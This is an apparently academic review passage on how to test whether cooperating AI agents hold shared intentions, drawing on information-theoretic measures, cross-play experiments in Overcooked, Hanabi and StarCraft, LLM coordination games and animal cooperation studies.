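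The table applies the conditions to two agents in a simulated kitchen, where J is getting a soup served. The first six rows come from Bratman, and the duty to inform comes from Cohen and Levesque. The absence of a predicted internal state doesn't show that the agents fail to cooperate, because other mechanisms could serve the same function. The predicted behaviour is evidence for a condition only if the tester has ruled out the rival explanation.

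| Condition | Behaviour it predicts | Internal state it predicts | Rival explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they J | If its usual task becomes impossible, the agent finds another way to get the soup served, and it helps a partner who is stuck | A lasting state that represents the joint outcome and rules out conflicting options | Shared reward has trained habits that usually produce soup |
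| Interlocking intentions | The agent passes up a chance to force or trick its partner into contributing, and works through the partner's own aim instead | A representation of the partner's aim as part of the way to J | Forcing or tricking the partner lowers the reward, or was impossible in training |
| Meshing sub-plans | The agent changes its plan before the two plans clash, even when its own way would have been easier | A representation of both plans and whether both can succeed | Joint training has produced routines that fit |
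| Mutual responsiveness | Each agent adjusts to unfamiliar changes in what the other does, in ways that help get the soup served | Information about the partner's actions that affects choices through its relevance to J | Both agents react to the same change in the kitchen, or merely avoid collisions |
| Persistence interdependence | The agent gives up J if its partner gives up for good, but not if the partner merely pauses | A link between its estimate of the partner's commitment and its own aim | The partner's withdrawal creates a situation the policy never met in training, and its play breaks down |
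| Common knowledge | The agent acts differently when both can see that they have seen something than when each has seen it privately | Information about what the partner knows, including what it knows about the agent | Identical training makes each agent act as if the other knew, whether or not it does |
| Duty to inform | An agent that privately learns that J is achieved, impossible or irrelevant tells its partner before leaving, and tries again if the message is lost | A lasting goal of making this mutually believed | The agent announces such things out of habit, or because announcing them raises the reward |

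## What the record of play can show

Most of the rival explanations in the table describe agents that do the right thing without responding to each other. The easiest evidence to gather against these explanations is the record of games in which nobody interfered, meaning the agents' scores and a log of what each one did.

### Four pairs that always win

Suppose two agents play a game with many rounds. In each round, each chooses left or right, and they win if they choose the same side. Pair A always goes left. Pair B goes left in even-numbered rounds and right in odd-numbered ones. In pair C, the first agent chooses at random, and the second sees that choice and copies it. All three pairs win every round, so we can't tell them apart by their rewards.

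The action log is more useful. *Mutual information* measures how many bits, on average, one agent's choice X tells an observer about the other's choice Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of choices that occurs. Pair A only ever plays (left, left), so its mutual information is log₂ 1 = 0. Pairs B and C each play (left, left) half the time and (right, right) the other half. For both, the sum is ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

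This puts pair B with pair C, although the agents in pair B ignore each other and only follow the round number. To remove the effect of the round number R, the tester can record many games, calculate the mutual information separately for each round, and take the average:

I(X; Y | R) = Σ p(r) I(X; Y | R = r).

In round 7, both agents in pair B go right in every game, so an observer learns nothing new about one agent's choice from seeing the other's, and the result is 0 bits. In pair C, the first agent goes left in about half of all seventh rounds and the second always makes the same choice, so the result is still 1 bit.

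This calculation exposed pair B only because the tester knew which common cause to look for. Suppose a fourth pair, D, loads a fresh list of random choices before each game, and both agents follow it. Their choices still share 1 bit of information given the round number. If the log leaves out the list, pair D can look exactly like pair C.

The tester can separate them by taking over one agent and choosing its side with a coin:

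| Pair | Wins in normal play | Mutual information | Mutual information given the round | Wins when a coin sets the first agent's side | Wins when a coin sets the second agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always left | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| B: follows the round number | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| C: second copies first | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| D: follows a hidden list | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |

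Only pair C keeps winning when the coin sets the first agent's side. When the coin sets the second agent's side, pair C does no better than the others, because its first agent never reacts to its partner. Bratman requires each agent to respond to the other, but in pair C only the second agent responds. Even the second agent may be copying its partner out of habit. If the rules changed so that opposite sides won, an agent that copied out of habit would keep copying and lose every round.

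### Games that a fixed sequence can win

Pairs A and B follow open-loop policies, which choose actions based only on the time step. Such policies can also win much more complicated games. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit of an army, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. Researchers used SMAC for years to compare cooperative learning methods, and the best methods came to win nearly every game on most maps. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents had to observe the battle to win it.

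Ellis and colleagues trained "open-loop" agents, which received only the time step and their own identity number, and compared them with agents that received the usual observations. With MAPPO, a standard training method, the open-loop teams won about as often as the ordinary teams on several maps. On others, such as one where eight marines face nine, they won less often than the ordinary teams but still had high win rates. The researchers then tried a second method, QMIX, on the maps that MAPPO's open-loop teams hadn't fully solved. Both methods failed on only four of the 14 maps.

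This was possible because each map always began with the same units in the same places, and little happened by chance afterwards. If the same actions always lead to the same results, a team can replay one good sequence. The open-loop agents could still see which actions were available, which gave them some information about enemy positions, because a unit can attack an enemy only when it is in range.

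An open-loop win shows that a map doesn't require agents to respond to each other, though ordinary agents on the same map might still do so. The failure of open-loop play doesn't show that winning agents respond to their partners, since they may be responding only to the enemy.

Ellis and colleagues repaired the benchmark by randomising the types of unit and their starting positions, and by giving units more realistic sight and attack ranges. After these changes, open-loop training failed to produce a good policy on any map. They also built a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure of seeing it, so its teammates may have to work out from its behaviour where to aim. Teams struggled to reach even modest win rates in the strictest setting, where no other agent could see that enemy, but some teams came close to winning consistently when every agent could see every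 enemy in range. The gap suggests these agents were poor at using what only a teammate could see.

The problem isn't limited to StarCraft. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined trained teams in 37 scenarios, including versions of Overcooked and Hanabi. In only 43% of them did agents with memory reliably outperform agents that reacted to the current observation alone. Tessera and colleagues also measured two kinds of link between agents' actions. *Action–action coupling* is the mutual information between two actions at the same moment, given what both agents currently observe. *Directed action information* asks instead how much agent i's past helps predict agent j's next action, once the observer knows j's own past:

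DAI(i → j) = (1/T) Σₜ I(τⁱₜ₋₁ ; aʲₜ | τʲₜ₋₁),

where τⁱₜ₋₁ is everything agent i has observed and done before time t, aʲₜ is agent j's action at time t, and T is the length of the game.

In the matching game, if the agents in pair B count rounds in memory and can't see a clock, their action–action coupling is 1 bit, although neither responds to the other. Their directed action information is zero, because each agent's own past is enough to predict its next choice. In pair C, the first agent's past does help predict what the second will do. Tessera and colleagues found that coordination often took the form of same-moment coupling. Among their three simplest communication and movement tasks, directed information was highest in the one where a speaker sees the goal and must guide a listener to it through short messages.

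Even directed information can come from a common cause. Suppose one kitchen agent sees the pot boil a moment before a second agent does. The first agent's reaction will help an observer predict the second agent's, though both are reacting only to the pot.

### Predators that gather without coordinating

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, measured coordination in several ways at once. In their simulation, two predators chase two prey around a small grid, and one predator can catch a prey alone. Some teams used independent learning, in which each agent keeps its own table of how good each action is in each situation. Others used central learning, in which the team shares one table covering every combination of its members' actions. Atif and colleagues varied the agents' speed and stamina, trained ten teams in each main condition,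 and wrote down their predictions for the smaller grid before measuring coordination. They used seven measures:

| Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|
| Splitting up | How often the two predators are nearest to different prey |
| Catching together | How many captures happen with both predators within one step of the prey |
| Flanking | How often two predators close to the same prey are on opposite sides of it |
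| Move dependence | Mutual information between the predators' moves in the same situation, minus the amount in shuffled data |
| Partner swap | How much longer captures take with a random partner or one from another training run |
| Pair beats its parts | Whether the pair gains more than its members' separate contributions would explain |
| Prey spacing | How far apart the two prey stay |

Partner swap and "pair beats its parts" need extra games with substitute partners, so a tester can't calculate them from the original record. If c(1, 2) is the number of captures per step by predators 1 and 2, and r stands for a predator that moves at random, the gain from hunting together is

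G = [c(1, 2) − c(r, r)] − [c(1, r) − c(r, r)] − [c(r, 2) − c(r, r)].

The first bracket is the pair's advantage over two random predators. The other two subtract each member's advantage without its usual partner. G is zero for two hunters that work independently. Atif and colleagues counted a team as coordinating only if G was positive and its predators also caught prey together or flanked them more often than random predators did.

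On the smaller grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. But they flanked less often in 21 of the 24, because they mostly approached from the same side, and the pair did better than its individual members in only two. Both of those cases disappeared when the agents always took their best move instead of occasionally moving at random. On the larger grid, no combination met the definition. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would behave much like this, though an observer might well call their joint catches teamwork.

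Predators trained centrally with a shared table took longer to catch their prey than independent ones in most comparisons, and they coordinated no more. In one setting on the smaller grid, they caught faster prey in 23.7 steps instead of 40.8 when both acted on the best joint move in the table. The pair also outperformed its individual members but still did not meet the full definition of coordination.

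Atif and colleagues intended move dependence to isolate coordination through the predators' moves, but found that it rises whenever both predators react to the same situation. Two independent predators choose at the same moment, each from its own table. If the measure held every detail of the situation fixed, their moves would be unrelated, so any dependence must come from details it doesn't hold fixed. For example, both predators may go right whenever the prey does.

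A programming default produced the same false signal. On the larger grid, agents often reached situations where several actions tied for the best rating in their tables and the agents had tried none of them. A common piece of code breaks such ties by taking the first action on the list, which here was a move to the right. Predators that shared this default never coordinated, but in all 12 comparisons they had higher move dependence than predators that broke ties at random.

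The task never required the agents to hunt together, so the results don't rule out that such agents can learn to. Comparing the agents with random predators may also hide some teamwork, because random movement often leaves two predators on opposite sides of their prey.

### Groups that guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination among language models that couldn't talk to one another. In every round, each of ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know what the others had guessed or how many others there were.

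Suppose the target is 183. If all ten agents guess the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can't win. Their guesses need to differ, for example with seven guessing 18 and three guessing 19.

Riedl used three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement the group. Riedl ran 200 groups with each prompt, and success rates didn't differ significantly between prompts.

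To look beyond success, Riedl used *partial information decomposition*, which divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Synergy is different from cooperation, though. Suppose two agents in the matching game each choose by tossing a coin and ignore the other. An observer can't tell from either choice alone whether they won, but can tell from both together. The choices therefore carry 1 bit of synergistic information about winning, even though the agents don't coordinate. Pairs A to D always win, so their choices carry no information about winning.

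Riedl's tests avoid this problem by measuring how much the agents' current guesses help predict later ones, or how far the group's next total will be from the target. The coin-tossers would score zero, because their current choices don't help predict the next round. Riedl also compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among agents within each round, which removes any lasting differences between agents. The other rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts how the agents' guesses relate to one another over time.

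With all three prompts, the group's current error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses would explain, judged against shuffled data. This evidence comes from pooling many groups. Tested individually, only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce.

The prompt about other agents had a clearer effect. It was the only prompt under which the current guesses of three agents carried significant information about the group's next error (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Groups given this prompt were also the most likely to contain agents with different habits, such as guessing consistently low. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both were more successful. Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both a common direction and complementary contributions.

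The strength of this evidence depends on the baseline. In one check, Riedl compared the groups with simulated agents that each search for the midpoint and ignore everyone else. After this correction, with guesses sorted into three size classes, only the groups told to think about others still showed significant synergy (p = 0.025). After a simpler correction for trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy, but the groups told to think about others did not (p = 0.991). Riedl considers the first correction the better test of coordination and attributes the reversal partly to sparse data.

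Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment shows that their wording changed how the groups behaved. Riedl didn't alter any guesses to test their effect, so we can't tell whether one agent's guess changed another's. The prompts also told every agent to help the group reach the target, so the results can't show that the agents would have adopted this goal on their own. Agents that don't know how many partners they have can hardly meet Bratman's condition that their intentions be out in the open.

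Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, defend tests of this kind. They argue that simpler measures, including mutual information, don't separate redundancy from synergy, so researchers who say that a team is more than the sum of its parts may mean different things. They propose synergy about task-relevant outcomes as a necessary condition for such claims. This condition is definite enough to test, but the example of the coin-tossers shows why it isn't sufficient for cooperation.

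Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no single measure of redundancy is best, and that some properties researchers want in one are incompatible. They recommend repeating an analysis with a second measure. They also warn that synergy in a record doesn't establish what would happen under an intervention. Their ladder of evidence starts with detecting and then locating synergy, and moves up to identifying causes, controlling the effect and predicting new cases. The record of play alone can support only the first two steps.

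### Signalling and listening

Many logs also include messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what the receiver does. An observer might expect agents to signal only if others listen, since signalling would otherwise be pointless.

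Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which they could send messages without penalty. The messages carried information about what the senders were about to do, but in some cases had no effect on the receivers. Lowe and colleagues conclude that signalling can be a by-product of the task and of how the agents' networks are built. An agent's regular announcement that the soup is ready could be such a by-product, so it is weak evidence of a joint commitment.

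Researchers often test for listening by calculating the mutual information between one agent's messages and the other's actions across a whole log. This can miss real listening. Suppose a sign in the matching game shows both agents at the start of each round whether the same side or opposite sides will win, and each rule applies half the time. The first agent picks a side at random and truthfully announces it, and the second copies or reverses that choice depending on the sign. Across all rounds, the second agent responds to "left" with left and right equally often, so the mutual information is 0 bits, although the agent uses every message. When calculated separately for each sign, the mutual information is 1 bit. The second agent is also better evidence than pair C of responsiveness that tracks the joint activity, because it adjusts its reply to what will make the pair win.

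Lowe and colleagues recommend a more direct measure, the *causal influence of communication*. The tester holds the receiver's observation fixed, tries each possible message, and calculates how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. This requires access to the receiver's policy as well as the log. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), high causal influence is necessary and sufficient for positive listening.

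Listening is still a low standard for cooperation. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand". Under the original definition, an agent listens if a single message changes its behaviour, so a driver who brakes when another sounds the horn is also listening.

### Influence and intention

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward-free measure of how cooperative an agent's actions are, called the *Intended Cooperation Value*. In the paper's opening example, two agents must both reach a target, and a locked cell blocks the second agent's shorter path. When the first agent steps on a key, the lock opens. The second agent now has an extra route, and its policy's choice of direction also becomes more certain.

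The main version of the measure gives the first agent credit for this increase in certainty. If an agent has |A| possible actions and its policy has entropy H, a measure of how spread out its choices are, its certainty is

log₂ |A| − H.

Selmonaj and colleagues process the agents' actions one at a time in a random order, calculate how much each action changes the certainty of the agents that haven't yet moved, and average these changes over the game. An agent with two possible moves has a certainty of 0 bits if each move has a 50% chance, and about 0.53 bits if the chances are 90% and 10%. Another version of the measure tests whether agents would make similar choices in each other's positions. Both versions need the agents' policies, since a log records only the action each agent took and not how likely it was.

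In a foraging game where agents must surround an apple to pick it up, the measure worked much as intended. When one agent took a position below the apple, the others became more certain where to go, and the team's prospects improved. In a game of tag, approaching predators also made their prey more certain what to do, presumably to flee, but the prey's prospects got worse. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that increased certainty can reflect either a positive or a negative contribution, so an observer can't tell from one agent's influence on another whether it helped.

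Helping a teammate does not show an intention to help. Selmonaj and colleagues say that the first agent deserves credit for its "intention" to open the path even if the second agent chooses another way at the same moment. But they calculate the effect that the action would have on a teammate who had yet to move. That effect is the same whether the first agent steps on the key to let its partner through or only because the key lies on its own route to the target, so it gets the same credit in both cases. For Bratman, only an agent that goes to the key to let its partner through might be acting on an intention that they both reach the target. A tester could try to tell the two cases apart by moving the key off the first agent's route, or by leaving the second agent's path open from the start, and seeing whether the first agent still goes to the key.

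## Tests that change or disturb the partner

Moving the key changes the agents' task. A tester can also change the partner by stopping it midway, delaying it or replacing it with an unfamiliar agent. Psychologists already stop and delay partners to study toddlers, apes and other subjects who can't describe their intentions.

### Partners who stop

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) studied children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees. Each played games and solved simple problems with an adult, who stopped taking part at a set point. Every child tried at least once to bring the adult back by communicating with him, but no chimpanzee did. According to *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, the chimpanzees instead invented and kept playing a solo version of the social game.

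The interruption mainly tests Bratman's first condition, that each participant intends that they do J together. Someone who only wants to make the toy move can carry on alone, but someone who wants to play together needs the partner to resume. How the subject restarts the game also bears on interlocking intentions. A child who points at the toy and looks at the adult is inviting him to rejoin, while a child who grabs his hands and moves them is trying to restart the game regardless of what he wants. Even pointing isn't conclusive, because a toddler may only have learned that looks and noises make adults do things. The test shows little about persistence interdependence, since a partner who pauses briefly hasn't abandoned the activity.

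Protests are also hard to interpret. In *Should I stay or should I go?*, Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues (2023) had a partner leave a joint activity with three-year-olds for either a selfish or a moral reason. They found no difference between the two conditions in whether the 60 children protested or let the partner go. Children this age may protest because they are annoyed that the game has stopped, rather than because of a view about what partners owe each other.

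Later work with apes weakens the contrast with children. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, an experimenter played tug-of-war with 18 adult chimpanzees and bonobos and five infant bonobos, then abruptly stopped. Adults readily signalled to the experimenter, more than 60% of them on the first trial. The infants rarely signalled, and never on their first trial. The chimpanzees in the 2006 study were young, so their age may partly explain why they didn't signal.

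*Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* reports that after ordinary interruptions, chimpanzees and bonobos usually went back to the same partner and continued the same kind of play, or groomed the same part of the body. This might show a joint commitment, but each ape may simply still have wanted to groom or be groomed.

Tomasello (2025), in *Shared Intentionality*, still proposes that only humans form joint goals. He holds that partners have a joint goal only if each has the goal that they act together and both know that they share it. He argues that if apes formed joint goals too, it would be unclear why they haven't developed human-like tools and institutions. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, uses Bratman's account to argue the opposite. Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast hunt in groups, and one may plan to drive the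 prey towards another. Kaufmann describes the hunters as having individual intentions with meshing sub-plans, but grants that they may only be chasing the same prey at the same time.

Kaufmann also suggests that chimpanzees' failures in experiments may reflect their preferences rather than their understanding. A chimpanzee that prefers to act alone may still collaborate when it has to. Similarly, a trained agent that ignores its partner may be unable to cooperate, or it may have nothing to gain from cooperating.

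### Partners who arrive late

In a common test of animal cooperation, a single rope runs around a food tray that is out of reach, and two animals can each grab one end. The tray slides towards them if both pull, but the rope comes loose if only one does. Once the animals have learned the task, the experimenter lets one in before the other.

Plotnik and colleagues (2011) found that elephants waited up to 45 seconds for a late partner, and understood that pulling was pointless when the partner couldn't reach the rope. Seed, Clayton and Emery (2008) found that rooks could solve the problem in pairs but generally failed to wait. This suggests that the rooks had succeeded because they arrived and pulled at the same time, which is close to coincidental coordination. A record of successful trials wouldn't reveal this.

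An animal that waits for its partner is responding to the partner, and apparently takes the partner's contribution to be necessary. But it may have no view about what the partner intends. An elephant could learn to wait until something is holding the other end of the rope, just as it might learn to wait for a gate to open.

Hiding the partners from each other tests whether their intentions are common knowledge between them. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes an experiment by Duguid and colleagues in which two chimpanzees were eating raisins when bananas appeared some distance away. Going for the bananas meant losing the raisins, and was a good choice only if both went. Usually one set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they succeeded much less often. They never communicated before leaving their raisins,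 although they could have made a noise or gestured over the barrier. Children in the same situation often did communicate.

The chimpanzees' usual method resembles pair C in the matching game, where only the second agent responds to the first. The barrier is informative because it gives partners who want to act together a reason to find out what the other will do. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* reports a review's finding that apes are most likely to communicate when one has information the other needs. Researchers could therefore vary whether the partner already has the information, which would also test Cohen and Levesque's duty to inform.

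### Stopping and delaying trained agents

A tester can easily stop a trained agent's partner by taking over its actions and making it stand still, but the agent's reaction is harder to interpret. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes what early Overcooked agents do when a human partner behaves slightly unusually, for example by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents stand in a corner, and others keep picking up and putting down the same onion. A partner who stops could cause the same breakdown, which would show only that the agent had never met the situation. An agent trained with a partner that never stops has no experience of this, unlike toddlers, who have seen many people stop playing.

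Some of the programs that language models wrote for Chirra and colleagues react to late or inactive partners. In one kitchen, a cook written by GPT-6 Astra waits when the pot needs one more ingredient and its partner is carrying one, but it stops waiting if the pot hasn't changed after six steps. In another kitchen, an agent holds up the right ingredient to show its partner what to cook. If it sees no activity for 40 steps, it goes to press a button that displays the recipe. It waits only 28 steps if the partner became active after an earlier attempt to help.

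These reactions look like the elephant's waiting and the child's signalling, but the code produces them with only a counter and a threshold. On the functional reading, a simple mechanism could still serve some of an intention's functions. But a planner who intends that the two of them cook would also look for ways to help in situations the rule doesn't cover. A tester should therefore interrupt the partner in ways the programmer probably didn't anticipate.

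Disturbing the link between agents can also show that they depend on each other even though they aren't acting together. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four language-model agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. In one case, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, 34 × 39 = 1326. The agents shared the store, but their instructions presented it as private and never mentioned other agents.

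In two independently built versions of the experiment, the two agents found each other's results in the shared store and both gave the right answer in 49 and 47 of 50 trials. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent its own store, joint success fell to zero in both versions, which shows that each agent's success depended on the other's work. But nobody had told the agents that a partner existed, and the notes didn't show who had written them, so the agents had little basis for intending to do anything *together*. Abrahamsson and colleagues say that future work should distinguish using another agent's output from intending to communicate.

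### Why agents fail with strangers

Cross-play replaces the whole partner. Early scores were low in both Hanabi and the original Overcooked, and researchers often blamed private conventions.

Gessler and colleagues distinguish three causes of the gap between self-play and cross-play. A training run may end with a poor policy, a good policy may break down in unfamiliar situations, or two policies may use incompatible conventions. They illustrate the second cause with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb, so they don't need a convention. Yet a Bob trained in self-play fails with a new Alice because he has learned only about his old partner's usual button. A Bob trained with an Alice who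 pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

To see how much this mattered in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues let agents from different training runs play together (cross-play) and saved every tenth state. They then started some self-play training games from those states, so the agents met more situations but still never trained with agents from other runs. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, ordinary agents scored 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play. With the extra starting states, they scored 184 and 140. In another kitchen, the cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. Poor preparation for unfamiliar situations therefore explained much of what had looked like a clash of conventions.

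Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that training with extra starting states wouldn't be enough for agents to coordinate with new partners. Recipes change, some agents can't see which dish to make, and delivering the wrong one can lose points. In results that Chirra and colleagues reproduce, agents trained with extra starting states scored 156 in self-play on one layout but −17 in cross-play.

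The programs that Chirra and colleagues studied beat the earlier methods in cross-play on all six original layouts. The language models that wrote the programs may have had the benchmark in their training data, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts when asked. These models also share a great deal of general knowledge, which cross-play between different models doesn't remove.

Hanabi shows more clearly what a private convention can do. Chirra and colleagues paired agents with a bot that follows conventions written by human players. Some of the models that wrote programs also received a written description of these conventions. The maximum score is 25:

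| Agent | With itself | With agents from other runs | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that encourages varied play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 19.69 | 19.43 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, conventions supplied | 21.53 | 21.11 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |

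The reinforcement-learning agents play almost perfectly with agents from other runs but badly with the bot. The language models' programs improve greatly once the models have read the conventions, and score close to the 21.05 that the bot gets when playing with itself. Since the game and its shared reward haven't changed, much of the earlier failure must have come from not knowing how the partner used hints.

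### Language models with copies and strangers

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used simpler games to see why language models fail. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and can turn a light on or leave it off. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can instead remove the wall, which takes 5 points off their score but lets Bob see the animal, so the pair finishes with 5.

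Suppose Alice signals, and p is the probability that Bob reads the light the way she means it. If he guesses, the expected score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This is better than 5 only if p is above 0.75. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so unless Alice has a reason to expect one over the other, she should remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither code was better but still chose "on means cat". OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought it natural for a light to warn of a dog. Each model's reasoning mentioned the partner and the joint reward, so this failure isn't good evidence that either model was ignoring the partner or the reward. Both lacked an accurate view of what the other would assume, which matters for Bratman's requirement that intentions be out in the open.

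Private conventions can't be the whole problem, because copies of the same model sometimes failed together too. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded with its copy, but two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and scored zero or less in 53% of games. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 with its copy, partly because it often removed the wall. Some models playing Alice didn't have even a private convention, since they turned the light on for both animals and Bob could learn nothing from it.

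Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy. This should have helped any model with a consistent idea of the natural code, but it made several worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of games. Now it did so in only about 5%, and instead turned the light on whichever animal it saw. It behaved as if it could rely on a shared convention that it didn't have.

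Copies do better in some other games. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested seven models on 300 word pairs in a signalling game in which players communicated by writing text. Copies of the same model could usually coordinate when the rules gave them freedom, while pairs of different models did consistently worse. Copies may interpret a message similarly because they share weights, not because they try to understand their partner.

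Competing clues can also lead sensible agents to make different choices. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, two programs could match by both choosing the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or both choosing the one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. Either choice is a sensible way to try to match a stranger, but two agents that chose different levers would fail.

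With a short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, Grok and GPT-5.2 removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game and scored 5 every time. But in a ten-round version, where partners have time to develop a code, the instruction lowered Grok's average from 95.80 to 50.00 because both players took the safe option in every round. They had become more reliable but no longer learned from each other, so an instruction that improves scores with strangers can also reduce the mutual responsiveness that Bratman requires.

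Newer models gave mixed results in the one-round game. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of games when it reasoned at length and in none when it reasoned briefly, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11%. Chirra and colleagues got much better results in other games, using newer models that could test and revise their programs before play, whereas Hayler and colleagues' models chose each move directly or wrote a program in one attempt. The older failures therefore don't show what language models can do today with time to prepare.

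### What cross-play can show

When an agent fails with strangers, it may lack experience, a shared code or information about its partner. A tester can supply these one at a time and see whether the score recovers, as it did when Gessler and colleagues supplied extra states and Chirra and colleagues supplied written conventions. If the agent still fails with all three and time to adapt, it becomes more likely that it doesn't respond to its partner in the right way.

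In some tasks, agents can easily succeed with partners they haven't trained with. In one of the original Overcooked kitchens, ordinary self-play agents scored 278 with both their training partners and unfamiliar ones. Gessler and colleagues suggest that this kitchen has few high-scoring strategies, so unfamiliar partners seldom act unexpectedly.

Even when partners must form a convention during play, only one of them may be adapting. In one program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for such a kitchen, the agent that can see the recipe always signals in the same way. Only the cook learns about its partner, by weighing 17 explanations of the signals and updating them after deliveries. Fable's programs for this layout still averaged 218 in cross-play.

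In a program GPT-6 Astra wrote for a related kitchen, the sender and the cook adapt to each other. The sender remembers which ingredient the cook added after each signal and reuses signals that worked. If the sender changes its signal while a dish is in progress, the cook can treat this as a correction and put the unwanted dish aside. This is mutual responsiveness that helps the pair serve the right dish. Unlike a cross-play score, the code shows which agent adjusts to which. Bratman's conditions also require each agent to intend that the other succeed through the other's own intention, and the code for reading signals doesn't settle whether they do.

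### Offers that agents ignore

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents take up a partner's offer to work together. They studied four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which had trained with varied partners so that they could work with new ones. To measure cooperation separately from reward, they counted cases in which one player's action made the other's possible.

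They describe each action by the facts it needs and the facts it makes true. Putting an onion on a counter makes "onion on the counter" true, and picking it up requires that fact. Two actions by different players are *interdependent* when

add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action),

where "add" is the set of facts the first action makes true and "pre" is the set the second needs. An interdependence is *constructive* if it meets two further requirements. The object must end up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it ends up in a served soup. It must also not go round in a loop, so the giver mustn't get it back unchanged and the receiver mustn't have had it before in the same state.

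Biswas and colleagues used two kitchens. In one, the players must cooperate to make soup. In the other, Counter Circuit, either player can make it alone, but passing onions across the middle counter is quicker than carrying them round. In Counter Circuit, they first paired each agent with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to collect.

The agents mostly left them there. COLE averaged 0.60 constructive interdependencies per game, compared with 4.43 if both players had followed the passing strategy. MEP averaged 0.83, compared with 6.59. HSP and FCP never took up an offer. Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, leaving a final sample of 31. The table shows how many offers the agents ignored:

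| Agent | Score with the scripted partner | Scripted partner's offers ignored | People's offers ignored, cooperation optional | People's offers ignored, cooperation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 89% | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 43 | 76% | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 0 | 100% | 81% | 41% |
| FCP | 0 | 100% | 98% | 37% |

An offer here is any action that could help the partner, such as putting an onion on a counter, so some of the refused offers may be onions that people put down only to free their hands. HSP and FCP scored zero, but an agent that ignored the onions and cooked alone would still have served some soup, so the scripted partner's behaviour probably put these agents in situations they couldn't handle. COLE and MEP did serve soup, so their refusals are better evidence that they weren't responding to what their partner was trying to do.

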